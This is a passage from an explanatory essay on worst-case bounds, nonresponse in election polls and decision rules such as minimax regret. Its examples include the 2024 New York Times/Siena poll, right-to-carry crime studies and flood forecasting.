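The record of election polls also suggests that a range of 0.7 to 99.4 percent is far too cautious. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 state-level polls, taken in the last three weeks before elections between 1998 and 2014, with the results. The average error was about twice what the reported margins implied, or about 3.5 points instead of 1.8 for a typical poll of 800 people. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) points out that these polls were neither random samples nor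 worst cases. A campaign manager who prepared equally for 1 percent and 99 percent would be ignoring credible information, which Dominitz and Manski themselves call nihilism.

Manski replies that when the data and well-supported assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that only weak conclusions are possible. The width shows how little the data establish without further assumptions. The record of past polls narrows the range for the 2024 poll only if non-respondents in 2024 differed from respondents about as much as in earlier elections. That may not be true, since the response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2016, and the New York Times poll had a much lower rate still. Dominitz and Manski say that the value of the historical evidence depends on its quality and on how stable election conditions are.

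I think the worst-case range still belongs in the analysis, though Cochran's objection is a good reason not to use it as a forecast. For the 2024 poll, the calculation shows that nearly all the precision in "54.4 percent, plus or minus 2.5" comes from the assumption about people who did not respond. A forecaster who finds the range too wide can narrow it with an assumption weaker than missing at random and defend that assumption openly.

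The objection also does not apply to every survey. In 1988, Manski was already arguing against the common view that bounds are "rarely informative", and his range of 20 to 59 percent for the homeless men excludes more than half of the possible values. How much a range needs to exclude depends on the question. If 90 percent of households had answered the bus survey and 60 percent of those had said yes, the range would have been 54 to 64 percent. The council would then have known, without assuming anything about the other households, that a majority wanted to use the line. A survey can establish a majority this way only if those who say yes make up more than half of the whole sample, including those who did not answer. In the actual bus survey, only 30 percent of the sample said yes.

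## What does each added assumption buy?

A forecaster who finds the worst-case range too wide can add assumptions one at a time, starting with the most believable, and write down the range after each. The forecaster stops at the last assumption they believe. Because every step is recorded, a more skeptical reader can use the range from an earlier step.

Suppose a price index stands at 100, and a forecaster wants to know its level in three years.

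| Assumptions so far | Range after three years |
|---|---|
| The index cannot be negative | 0 or more |
| It also changes by at most 5 a year | 85 to 115 |
| It also never falls | 100 to 115 |
| It also grows by 1 to 3 percent a year | 103.0 to 109.3 |
| It grows by exactly 2 percent a year | 106.1 |

The forecaster might accept the limit of 5 a year because the index has never moved faster, and "never falls" because the firms in the index rarely cut prices. The last row is more precise, but few people would believe that growth will be exactly 2 percent in each of the three years, so almost no forecaster should report that row's forecast as their conclusion.

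How much an assumption narrows the range depends on what the forecaster has already assumed. In the table, "never falls" removes 15 points from the range. If the forecaster had started with it, the range would have been 100 or more, and adding the yearly limit would then have capped it at 115.

A forecaster can also stop adding assumptions once the question is answered, even if more would be believable. If a pension fund only needs to know whether the index will be at least 95, the yearly limit does not settle the question, but adding "never falls" does, so the growth rate is irrelevant. If the index drops to 97 next year, the forecaster has to discard "never falls" and everything below it, but can keep the yearly limit.

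### Limiting the gap between seen and unseen cases

The bus survey analyst assumed that silent households differed from the others by at most 10 points. This is a bounded-variation assumption, and the range that follows from it has a simple formula. The population average from the worst-case calculation, *pm* + (1 − *p*)*u*, equals *m* + (1 − *p*)(*u* − *m*), where *p* is the observed share of the population, *m* its average and *u* everyone else's. If the gap *u* − *m* is between −*d* and *d*, then

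*m* − (1 − *p*)*d* ≤ population average ≤ *m* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Setting *d* to zero gives the missing-at-random estimate, *m*. Raising *d* widens the range until it reaches the worst-case bound.

Dominitz and Manski applied assumptions of this kind to the New York Times/Siena poll in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Support for Trump in the poll was 54.4 percent, and the response rate was 1.4 percent. The second row below uses one of their assumptions, and the other rows follow from the formula.

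| Assumption about people who did not respond | Trump's support among registered voters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 99.4% |
| Between 30 and 70 percent of them prefer Trump | 30.3% to 69.8% |
| They differ from respondents by at most 10 points | 44.5% to 64.3% |
| They differ by at most 5 points | 49.5% to 59.3% |
| They differ by at most 3 points | 51.4% to 57.4% |
| They do not differ | 54.4% |

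Dominitz and Manski support the 30-to-70 assumption with a Pew Research Center poll in which 32 percent of registered voters called themselves Republicans and 33 percent Democrats. If nearly all partisans back their party's candidate, each candidate gets at least about a third of the vote, whatever the remaining voters do. This mild assumption removes more than half of the worst-case range. But Pew's response rate was only 4 percent, so the assumption still relies on a belief about people who did not answer a poll.

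A pollster who knows more about some voters than others can set a separate limit for each group. Suppose the pollster believes that, among non-respondents, Trump has the support of 85 to 95 percent of Republicans, 5 to 15 percent of Democrats and 30 to 70 percent of the rest. With Pew's shares for the three groups, between 39 and 60 percent of all non-respondents prefer Trump, a range about half as wide as 30 to 70. Information on voters' backgrounds could not narrow the worst-case range, but it helps once the pollster is willing to assume something about each group.

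Dominitz and Manski also consider the direction of the gap. Supporters of the trailing candidate, then Biden, may be less willing to talk to pollsters. If non-respondents are less favorable to Trump than respondents by 0 to 10 points, Trump's support is between 44.5 and 54.4 percent. This range is half as wide as the one for a gap of up to 10 points in either direction, but it doesn't help establish a majority for Trump, because knowing the direction rules out only the higher values. If Trump's supporters were the reluctant ones, a gap of 0 to 10 points would put his support between 54.4 and 64.3 percent, and the majority would be certain. Dominitz and Manski cite a study of the 2020 polls, "Reluctant Republicans, Eager Democrats?", whose title raises that possibility.

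### How large a gap would overturn the conclusion?

Trump has a majority at every point in the range as long as the lower end is above 50 percent. From the formula, this requires

*d* < (*m* − 0.5)/(1 − *p*) = 0.044/0.986 ≈ 0.045

So the majority finding follows from the data only if the researcher assumes the gap is smaller than about 4.5 points. Econometricians call this threshold a breakdown value, the point at which a conclusion stops following from the data as the researcher weakens an assumption.

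The breakdown value in the bus survey was 20 points (10 points above a majority, divided by the half of households that did not answer). That conclusion was much safer than the poll's, partly because the majority was larger and partly because more people responded. Further declines in the response rate matter less when it is already very low. The majority in the 54.4 percent result would have held with a gap between respondents and nonrespondents of up to about 7 points at the 36 percent response rate that Pew's telephone polls had in 1997, just under 5 points at 9 percent, and 4.5 points at 1.4 percent. It could matter more whether the few people who still answer have become less typical. The response rate alone cannot establish that, because bias depends on how strongly people's willingness to respond is related to their preferences.

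These figures leave out sampling error. If random sampling had overstated Trump's support among respondents by 2.5 points, the true figure in that group would be 51.9 percent, and a gap of 2 points would remove the majority.

### What past polls reveal about the gap

A breakdown value is useful only if someone can judge whether a gap that large is plausible. Earlier polls are the most obvious evidence. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues sort the 4,221 state polls in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* by type of election. For each type, the table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points and how often the polls' 95 percent intervals contained the result. The remainder is the error left after removing random sampling error, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent, so that their squares add.

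| Election | Total error | Expected from random sampling | Remainder | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 74% |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 88% |

Nearly everyone is a non-respondent in a modern poll, so if non-response caused the entire remainder, the typical gap would be about the same size as that remainder, from 1.5 to 3.3 points. Overturning the majority finding would take a gap of 4.5 points, which is three times the typical presidential figure but only about 1.4 times the figure for governors.

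Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found that polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, with an average shared error of about 2 points. Averaging several polls reduces sampling error but not the shared error. Across all the elections, the errors were centered near zero, so the record gives no reason to expect an error in favor of one party.

These numbers don't directly give a limit on the gap. They include errors from predicting who will vote, from missing people the pollsters could not reach, and from misleading questions. Some of these errors may cancel, so a poll can be accurate even when respondents and non-respondents differ a lot. The numbers also describe typical errors, while a bounded-variation assumption needs a limit that the gap will not exceed.

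Timing also makes the comparison harder. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used polls from the last three weeks of a campaign to limit the effect of voters changing their minds. The poll of Trump and Biden took place about four months before the election, and no election result could ever check it because Biden withdrew later in July. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that the usual models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the vote. The historical record therefore makes a gap of 2 or 3 points easy to believe, but gives much weaker grounds for ruling out a gap of 5.

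### Is "missing at random" ever good enough?

Most researchers assume that the gap between respondents and non-respondents is zero, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and education. The statistician Donald Rubin defended this approach in 1977, arguing that the more background variables researchers record, the more likely those variables are to account for who responds. If a survey records enough of them, any remaining gap between respondents and non-respondents with the same characteristics should be small. In 2021, Rubin's frequent co-author Roderick Little wrote that Rubin considers the assumption often justified when the observed data are rich enough, but cautioned that researchers usually cannot tell from those data whether it holds.

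Economists have been more doubtful, because data are often missing for reasons related to the outcome. The standard example is wages. If people take a job only when it pays more than their personal minimum, researchers see the wages people accepted but not the low offers others turned down. Even two people with the same age and schooling may have had very different offers.

Manski also denies that adding background variables always helps. Suppose a town has 100 homeowners and 100 renters. In a survey, 60 owners respond and 42 of them say yes, while 40 renters respond and 8 say yes. Half of the nonrespondents in each group would have said yes. Overall, 50 percent of respondents say yes, which matches the true share for the town. But a researcher who adjusts for housing gives equal weight to the owners' 70 percent and the renters' 20 percent, and gets 45 percent. The adjustment introduces an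 error because the answers are missing at random in the town as a whole but not within each group.

Examples like this one show that the improvement is not guaranteed, but they don't show that it is rare. Where researchers have recorded the main reasons for not responding, Rubin's argument is a good reason to expect a smaller gap, but a weaker reason to expect a gap of zero. Dominitz and Manski note that Rubin, in the 1976 paper that introduced the idea, urged statisticians to consider the process that causes missing data far more often than they did.

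In the 1970s, econometricians developed selection models, which describe how people decide whether to respond or to work. Like the missing-at-random assumption, these models give a single number, but they need strong assumptions that economists also came to doubt. With a bounded-variation assumption, researchers don't have to choose between the two approaches. Someone who thinks data are roughly missing at random can set a small *d* and check whether the conclusion still holds.

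### Combining ranges

Researchers can sometimes narrow a range by assuming that several groups are alike. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients have worst-case survival ranges of 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent, and 50 to 100 percent. The invented records below would produce those ranges if each clinician had 100 patients and gave the treatment to some of them.

| Clinician | Patients treated | Treated patients who survived | Possible survival rate if all 100 had been treated |
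|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 40% to 70% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20% to 60% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% to 100% |

Suppose the three groups of patients would have had the same survival rate if everyone had received the treatment. That rate must lie in all three groups' ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. This range is called an intersection bound. Without the assumption, the range for all 300 patients would be 37 to 77 percent.

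Clinician A's range is the narrowest, but it does not affect the combined range, whose lower end comes from C and upper end from B. Pooling the records is also misleading here, because 110 of the 180 treated patients survived, and that 61 percent is just outside the combined range. If the three groups really are alike, the treated patients cannot have been typical of all patients.

Data can contradict the assumption that groups are alike, unlike the assumption that survey answers are missing at random. If a fourth clinician's range were 65 to 90 percent, no single rate would fit all four. In large samples with accurate records, this would show that the patients differ, but in small samples it could also be due to chance.

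Overlapping ranges do not prove that the patients are alike. The true rates for A, B and C could be 42, 25 and 55 percent, which average 41 percent and are all consistent with the records. A very narrow combined range could reflect excellent evidence, or a false assumption that the data come close to contradicting. This would be a concern if the fourth clinician's range were 59 to 90 percent, which would make the combined range 59 to 60. Molinari adds that researchers who use a wider range than their assumptions imply, often because it is easier to calculate, are less likely to discover that an assumption is false.

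### Assumptions that link places and years

A forecaster usually has to connect the future to the past, and the same methods apply. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) studied laws that require officials to issue a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets set conditions. They compared Virginia, which adopted such a law in 1989, with Maryland and Illinois, which had not.

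Earlier studies disagreed about how right-to-carry laws affect crime. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2016), in *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime*, found that the estimates varied substantially with each modeling choice they examined, and advised against basing policy on any single model.

The three assumptions from the earlier crime example also give different answers for murder. According to FBI figures, Virginia had about 7.8 murders per 100,000 people in 1988 and 8.8 in 1990, while Maryland had 9.7 and then 11.5. The law raised Virginia's murder rate by 1.0 if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same, lowered it by 2.7 if it would otherwise have matched Maryland's, and lowered it by 0.8 if it would otherwise have risen by the same amount as Maryland's.

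Manski and Pepper replaced each of these exact assumptions with a bounded one, and the bounded assumptions can be combined by intersection. The limits here are illustrative and not theirs.

- If Virginia's rate without the law would have moved by at most 2 from its 1988 level, it would have been between 5.8 and 9.8 in 1990.
- If it would also have been within 3 of Maryland's, it would have been between 8.5 and 9.8. The actual rate was 8.8, so the law did something between lowering the rate by 1.0 and raising it by 0.3.
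- If its change would also have been within 0.5 of Maryland's, it would have been between 9.1 and 9.8, and the law lowered the rate by 0.3 to 1.0.

The third assumption determines the direction of the effect. The breakdown value is 0.8, which is the size of the estimated effect when the two states' changes are assumed to be equal. If those changes could have differed by more than 0.8, the law might have raised the murder rate.

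Under the assumptions Manski and Pepper considered reasonable, the law increased some violent and property crimes, reduced others, and had effects on still others that changed over the years. More recent studies, with longer records and more states, have mostly concluded that these laws increase violent crime. These studies rely on stronger assumptions about how the states would have compared without the laws, so it matters how much those assumptions could be relaxed before the conclusion changed.

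In 2023, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a general method for answering that question. Researchers who compare changes between two groups assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. They usually check whether the groups moved together before the policy. But groups that pass this check might still have diverged later without the policy, and in a small or noisy sample, groups can pass even though their earlier trends differed.

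Rambachan and Roth allow the trends to diverge after the policy, but use the earlier trends to limit the divergence. In one version, the difference between the groups can shift in any period by at most *M* times its largest shift between two periods before the policy. Setting *M* to zero restores exact parallel trends. In another, the groups may already be drifting apart, and the researcher limits how sharply the rate of drift can change.

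In the earlier invented crime example, parallel trends implied that policy B cut the crime rate by 2. Suppose the difference between the two groups had never shifted by more than 0.5 from one period to the next before the switch. If *M* is 1, the policy cut crime by between 1.5 and 2.5. If *M* is 2, the range is 1 to 3. The range reaches zero when *M* is 4, which is the breakdown value. Shifts can accumulate, so if *M* is 1, the uncertainty three periods after the switch is 1.5 in each direction instead of 0.5. The price index forecast widened for the same reason.

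Rambachan and Roth also account for sampling error. In an example that accompanies their software, they examine the states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, in 2014. Assuming parallel trends, the expansion raised insurance coverage by about 5 percentage points in the first year. They can still conclude that coverage rose unless the trends are allowed to diverge by about twice as much as they ever did before the expansion.

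### Who sets the limits?

Researchers still have to decide whether a gap of 5 points or an *M* of 2 is large enough. Manski and Pepper looked to how crime rates had varied before Virginia's law, and described their choices only as assumptions they believed "worthy of consideration". Rambachan and Roth recommend thinking about why trends might diverge. The size of past shocks is a sensible guide if the concern is sudden economic shocks, but limiting how sharply the drift can change makes more sense if the concern is a slow change in the population.

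Both approaches assume that the past indicates how wrong an assumption can be. That is weaker than assuming that nothing changes, but it can still fail. For example, a state that changes its gun laws during a crime wave may soon diverge from its neighbors more than it ever has.

Researchers can also choose limits that favor the answer they want. A pollster can announce a majority for Trump by setting the gap at 4 points instead of 5, and very few people could say why 4 is more credible. Reporting the breakdown value makes this harder, because every reader can see that the conclusion depends on a gap below 4.5 points and compare that with their own view. Readers must still judge whether the gap is that small, and those who know little about polling may have no view. The breakdown value also tests only one assumption at a time, and calculating the 4.5 points assumes that the pollsters drew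 a random sample and that people answered truthfully.

Better evidence can make the conclusion depend less on judgment. Dominitz and Manski suggest following up with non-respondents and comparing what they say with election results. Suppose a pollster tried much harder to reach a random sample of the people who ignored the first call, persuaded 60 percent of them to answer, and found that 52 percent of those who answered preferred Trump. The pollster would still have to guess about the other 40 percent. But if support for Trump in that group differed by at most 10 points from support among those who answered, his support among all non-respondents would be between 48 and 56 percent. The range was almost 20 points wide when the same 10-point limit was applied to everyone who ignored the first call.

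## How does a forecaster get from a range to a number or a decision?

The city council knows only that between 30 and 80 percent of all households would use the bus line if it assumes nothing about the households that didn't respond. It still has to decide whether to build the line, just as some forecasters have to publish a single number. Decision theory offers several rules for making such choices, and they can give different answers from the same range.

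### Rules for choosing under uncertainty

Suppose that if the city builds the line, it gains $100,000 for each percentage point the share is above 50 and loses $100,000 for each point below. It then loses $2 million if the share is 30 percent and gains $3 million if the share is 80 percent. If it doesn't build, it gains and loses nothing.

Each share from 30 to 80 percent is a possible true value, or "state of nature", and together these shares form the council's state space. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the state space as ultimately subjective, though data can eliminate some states.

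One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Nearly all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated action. Over the analyst's narrower range of 55 to 65 percent, building dominates not building. Over the wider range of 30 to 80 percent, neither action dominates, because building is better in some states and worse in others, so the council needs another rule.

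A decision maker could maximize expected welfare by giving each state a probability and choosing the action with the best average result. Someone who considers every share from 30 to 80 percent equally likely expects 55 percent and builds the line, while someone whose probabilities give an expected share of 45 percent does not.

Two other rules need no probabilities. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An action's regret in a given state is how far its result falls short of the best result available in that state, and the rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

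| Action | Result at 30% | Result at 80% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −$2 million | +$3 million | −$2 million | $2 million (at 30%) |
| Do not build | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3 million (at 80%) |

A planner using maximin would reject the line, while one using minimax regret would build it. The table only needs to show the two ends of the range because the results change steadily with the share.

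Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic". A council that followed it would refuse to build even if the range were 45 to 95 percent, because the line would lose money at 45. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a more general result about choosing between an existing policy and a new one when data cannot establish which is better. The method of using sample data with the best worst case keeps the existing policy whatever the sample contains. Dominance doesn't help either, because it cannot rule out any method, however strange.

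Manski prefers minimax regret because the largest regret measures how much a decision maker could lose through ignorance. A council that builds the line can be sure it is within $2 million of the best choice. But Manski does not call the choice optimal, because in his view, when no action dominates, one can only defend a choice as "reasonable".

### Forecasting as a decision

The economists Timothy Christensen, Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide apply these rules to prediction in *Robust Forecasting*. They treat publishing a forecast as an action and score the result with a loss function, which sets the penalty for each kind of error. Their range of probabilities can come from models that fit past records equally well but disagree about the next outcome, or from the possibility that past patterns will change.

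Suppose that a river will flood next spring with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A forecaster has to publish a single probability, *d*. Under squared error, she loses (1 − *d*)² if the river floods and *d*² if it does not. If the true probability is *p*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *d*)² + (1 − *p*)*d*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *d*)²

Even someone who knew *p* would expect to lose *p*(1 − *p*), because floods would still be partly a matter of chance. The forecaster's regret is her expected loss beyond that amount, which is (*p* − *d*)², the squared distance between her forecast and the true probability. It is largest at whichever end of the range is farther from *d*, so the minimax-regret forecast is the midpoint, 0.4. With that forecast, her regret is at most 0.2², or 0.04.

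Minimax, the version of maximin for losses, gives 0.5. A forecaster who publishes 0.5 loses 0.25 whether or not the river floods. If she publishes the midpoint, 0.4, and the true probability is 0.6, she expects to lose 0.28. But if the true probability is 0.2, the forecast of 0.5 has a regret of 0.09, more than twice the midpoint's largest regret. If the range were 0.1 to 0.3, minimax would give 0.3, the end nearest 0.5. Minimax favors forecasts near 0.5 because it counts the part of the loss that no forecast could avoid, which is greatest for events with even odds. This makes it a poor rule for someone who wants a forecast close to the true probability.

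Log loss punishes confident misses more severely. The forecaster loses −log *d* if the river floods and −log(1 − *d*) if it does not. Someone who knew *p* would expect to lose the entropy, *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The regret is what the forecaster expects to lose beyond that:

regret at *p* = −*p* log *d* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *d*) − *h*(*p*)

For any forecast, this is largest at one end of the range. Call the lower end *a* and the upper end *b*. Raising *d* increases the regret at *a* and reduces it at *b*, so the best forecast makes the two equal:

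−*a* log *d* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *d*) − *h*(*a*) = −*b* log *d* − (1 − *b*) log(1 − *d*) − *h*(*b*)

Collecting the terms in *d* gives the log-odds of the forecast:

log(*d*/(1 − *d*)) = (*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*))/(*b* − *a*)

With natural logarithms, the entropies *h*(0.2) and *h*(0.6) are 0.5004 and 0.6730. The log-odds of the forecast are −0.1726/0.4, or about −0.43, so the forecast is 0.394, with a regret of 0.086 at both ends of the range. The December 2020 draft of *Robust Forecasting* has the two entropies in the opposite order, which would give 0.606. This must be a slip, because 0.606 is outside the range and a forecast of 0.6 would have less regret in every state. The minimax forecast under log loss is again 0.5.

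Many users of a forecast only need to choose between two actions. Suppose flood barriers cost a town $1 million and would prevent $3 million of damage if the river flooded. The barriers are worth the money if the probability of a flood is above one third, which is inside the range of 0.2 to 0.6. The largest regret is $0.4 million with the barriers (if the probability is 0.2) and $0.8 million without them (if it is 0.6), so the minimax-regret choice is to put them up. With two actions like these, minimax regret always reduces to checking whether the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

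*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski 2021) analyzes the same kind of decision in medicine, where a doctor should treat a disease aggressively if the probability of illness is above a threshold and otherwise only monitor the patient. Manski notes that forecasters usually choose squared error out of tradition and convenience, not because it matches anyone's actual losses. A published forecast of 0.4 would lead this town to the minimax-regret choice, while 0.5 could mislead a town with a threshold of 0.45. A town couldn't tell from either number how large its regret might be.

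### The midpoint predictor and the total margin of error

Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, used the midpoint to predict outcomes from surveys with missing answers. If *r* is the response rate and *m* the share of respondents who say yes, the midpoint of the worst-case range is

*rm* + (1 − *r*)/2

For the New York Times/Siena poll, *r* is 0.0136 and *m* is 0.544, which gives 50.1 percent for Trump.

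Statisticians measure the total error of an estimate by its mean square error, the sum of its variance and its squared bias. Under squared error, this is also the regret of using the estimate as a forecast. With *N* respondents, the largest mean square error of the midpoint is

¼[*r*²/*N* + (1 − *r*)²]

The term with *N* is the sampling error, and the other is the bias if all or none of the missing people would have said yes. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes that pollsters report the square root of this figure as the "total margin of error". Trump's result in the Times poll then becomes 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 percentage points.

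An unlimited number of respondents at the same response rate would remove the sampling error, but the midpoint could still be wrong by 49.3 points. The respondents' average could be wrong by more. If 54.4 percent of respondents prefer Trump but nobody else does, the average is wrong by 53.7 points. If all the respondents had preferred Trump and nobody else had, it would have been wrong by 98.6 points, twice the midpoint's largest possible error.

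The midpoint achieves this by barely depending on the poll's results. If every respondent had preferred Trump, it would have been 50.7 percent, and if none had, 49.3 percent. A reader who saw only "50.1 percent" might think the race was close, but the number is near 50 mostly because one half is the middle of the scale. The midpoint becomes more informative if the pollster assumes something about the people who did not respond.

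| Assumption about people who did not respond | Midpoint for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30 and 70 percent of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| They differ from respondents by at most 10 points | 54.4% | 9.9 points |
| They are less favorable to Trump by 0 to 10 points | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| They do not differ | 54.4% | 1.3 points |

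Dominitz and Manski calculated most of these figures, and the row for a gap of at most 10 points follows from their formula. The conventional estimate of 54.4 percent is also the midpoint whenever the gap could be equally large in either direction, so a pollster could keep the usual headline figure and change only the margin. A pollster who thinks Biden's supporters were the reluctant ones would report that Trump had slightly less than half.

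The total margin of error should be compared with the typical sampling error of 1.3 points, not with the usual margin of 2.5. Pollsters get the usual margin by multiplying the sampling error by 1.96 to form a 95 percent interval, while the total margin is the square root of the mean square error, without that multiplier. The total margin also describes the worst state on the list.

The formula helps a researcher decide how to spend a survey budget. Suppose a city can afford either a quick survey with 10,000 respondents and a 50 percent response rate, or a careful one with 200 respondents and a 90 percent response rate. The total margin of error is 25 points for the quick survey and about 6 for the careful one. This comparison relies on squared error and on planning for the worst case. In *More data or better data* (2018), an LSE blog post on their work, Dominitz and Manski say that having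 to name a decision rule and a loss function is both the strength and the vulnerability of the approach.

### Dividing people between treatments

A planner who makes decisions for many people can sometimes assign different people to different actions. In the invented hospital, between 30 and 90 percent of patients would recover if all had surgery, and between 36 and 76 percent if all had medication. Under maximin, the planner gives everyone medication because its lowest possible recovery rate, 36 percent, is higher than surgery's 30 percent. Under minimax regret, if everyone must have the same treatment, the planner chooses surgery because it could be worse than medication by at most 46 percentage points, while medication could be worse than surgery by as much as 54.

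If the hospital can divide its patients, minimax regret recommends a mixture. Writing *L* and *U* for the lower and upper ends of each treatment's range, the formula that Manski gives is

share given surgery = (*U*surgery − *L*medication) / [(*U*surgery − *L*medication) + (*U*medication − *L*surgery)]

The share of patients given surgery is 54/(54 + 46), or 54 percent. If surgery is better by 54 points, having 46 percent of patients on medication puts the recovery rate 24.8 points below the best possible. If medication is better by 46 points, having 54 percent in surgery produces the same shortfall. The largest regret is therefore about half of what it would be if everyone had surgery.

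If a hospital divides patients between two treatments, some certainly receive the worse one, unless the treatments are equally good. But if the hospital divides them at random, it learns which treatment is better and can give it to later patients.

The recommended mixture depends on how the planner measures regret. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, average the square of regret across possible samples, which gives large losses extra weight. They find that the best rule always divides people between the two treatments, however narrow the range, and that the split approaches half and half as the range widens.

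### When the ends of the range are estimates

So far, we have assumed that the decision maker knows the ends of the range, but in practice those ends are usually estimated from a sample. Treating the estimates as exact, which Manski calls "as-if" optimization, can lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose a job-training program changes each participant's yearly income, after costs, by somewhere between −$1,000 and an upper limit that researchers estimate at $900. If these figures are exact, the largest possible regret is $1,000 from adopting the program and $900 from rejecting it, so the planner rejects it. But suppose the estimate of the upper limit is imprecise, and the true limit is equally likely to be −$600 or $2,400. If it is −$600, the program is harmful and rejecting it causes no regret, but if it is $2,400, rejecting the program could cause a regret of $2,400. The largest regret from rejecting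 it therefore averages $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 from adopting it, so the planner should adopt the program.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) developed this approach in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, which supersedes the 2020 draft on forecasting and covers choices among a limited number of options, mainly treatments and prices. For each option, they calculate the largest regret given the quantities that data can reveal, then average it over the uncertainty in the estimates of those quantities. They choose the option with the smallest average and prove that any rule that behaves differently in large samples is worse by this criterion. They applied the method to 14 randomized trials of job-training programs to decide whether to offer training to young people in Germany, and for some groups its recommendations differed from those of the as-if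 approach.

### Why not put probabilities on the range?

A Bayesian would find much of this unnecessary. They can put a probability distribution over the values from 0.2 to 0.6 and publish its average, which minimizes expected loss under both squared error and log loss. They can then use that average for every decision about the flood, without choosing between maximin and minimax regret.

Bayesians can also point out that a minimax-regret forecaster acts as if she held a rather odd belief. Under squared error, she forecasts 0.4, as would a Bayesian who was certain that the probability of a flood was exactly 0.2 or 0.6 and thought the two equally likely. Under log loss, she forecasts 0.394, as would a Bayesian who gave 0.6 a 48 percent chance and 0.2 a 52 percent chance. Few people believe this about a river, and their beliefs about it should not depend on the loss function.

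The usual reply, as to Rubin's proposal for missing answers, is that the data cannot correct a poor choice of distribution. In ordinary estimation, Bayesians who start with different beliefs come to agree as data accumulate, but in the bus survey they do not. A researcher who expects 60 percent of the silent households to use the line forecasts 60 percent for all households, and one who expects 20 percent forecasts 40 percent. If the city surveys a million more households, half of them answer, and 60 percent of those say yes, the forecasts will still be 60 and 40, and one researcher would build the line while the other would not. As Christensen and colleagues put it, the decision depends on the starting belief even in the limit.

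This is a reason to ask where a belief comes from, but it does not show that having one is a mistake. A belief about households that did not respond could come from earlier surveys in which researchers reached such households. Judging by past election polls, a gap of 3 points is far more likely than one of 40, but the worst-case midpoint does not use that evidence. Manski accepts that maximizing expected welfare is appealing when someone has a credible basis for the probabilities, so much of the disagreement is about how often such a basis exists.

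Manski describes a compromise in which planners state only upper and lower limits for the probabilities, then minimize the largest average regret those limits allow. Christensen and colleagues offer another, using averages for what can be learned from the data and worst cases for the rest. Decisions made their way still depend on the set of possibilities, but in large samples they no longer depend on the choice of starting belief.

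### The menu and the edges

One problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose the council learns that it could turn the bus route into parking, which would gain $2.5 million if only 30 percent of households would use the bus and lose $3 million if 80 percent would.

| Action | Largest regret without the parking option | Largest regret with it |
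|---|---|---|
| Build the line | $2 million | $4.5 million (at 30%) |
| Do not build | $3 million | $3 million (at 80%) |
| Turn the route into parking | | $6 million (at 80%) |

The council now decides not to build anything, even though nothing about the bus line has changed and parking is the worst option on the list by this rule. Under expected welfare or maximin, adding an option that nobody chooses would make no difference. A defender can reply that regret is supposed to measure the distance from the best available result, and that the parking option increases the regret of building the line if few people would ride the bus. But if listing more alternatives can change the decision, whoever writes the list has a lot of power over it.

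The problem is smaller for probability forecasts. Under squared error and log loss, the best forecast is the true probability, which is always one of the available forecasts.

Another problem, which applies fully to forecasts, is that the result depends on the ends of the range. If the council excluded shares above 69 percent, the largest regret from not building would fall to $1.9 million, and minimax regret would reject the line. The decision therefore depends on whether the state space includes shares of 70 to 80 percent, even if everyone considers them unlikely. Similarly, raising the upper limit for the flood from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the midpoint from 0.4 to 0.5, however improbable the added values are. In slides for a 2021 talk on *Robust Forecasting*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide warned that "paranoia can lead to weak performance in regular periods".

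Which states are credible enough to include is again a matter of judgment, so it helps to report a breakdown value for the end of the range, the point at which the decision changes. Here, the council should build the line as long as it considers a share of 70 percent or higher credible. That threshold is easier to debate than the whole range.

These difficulties may partly explain why minimax and minimax regret are very rarely applied, which Dominitz and Manski acknowledge. Their explanation puts more emphasis on computation, since finding the largest regret over a complicated state space can be hard.

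### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All of these rules begin with a list of states. Manski calls it a list of "known unknowns" and says that decision theory does not try to address what is missing from it. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford called such missing items "unconceived alternatives", meaning scientific theories that nobody has yet thought of but that would explain the evidence as well as the accepted ones.

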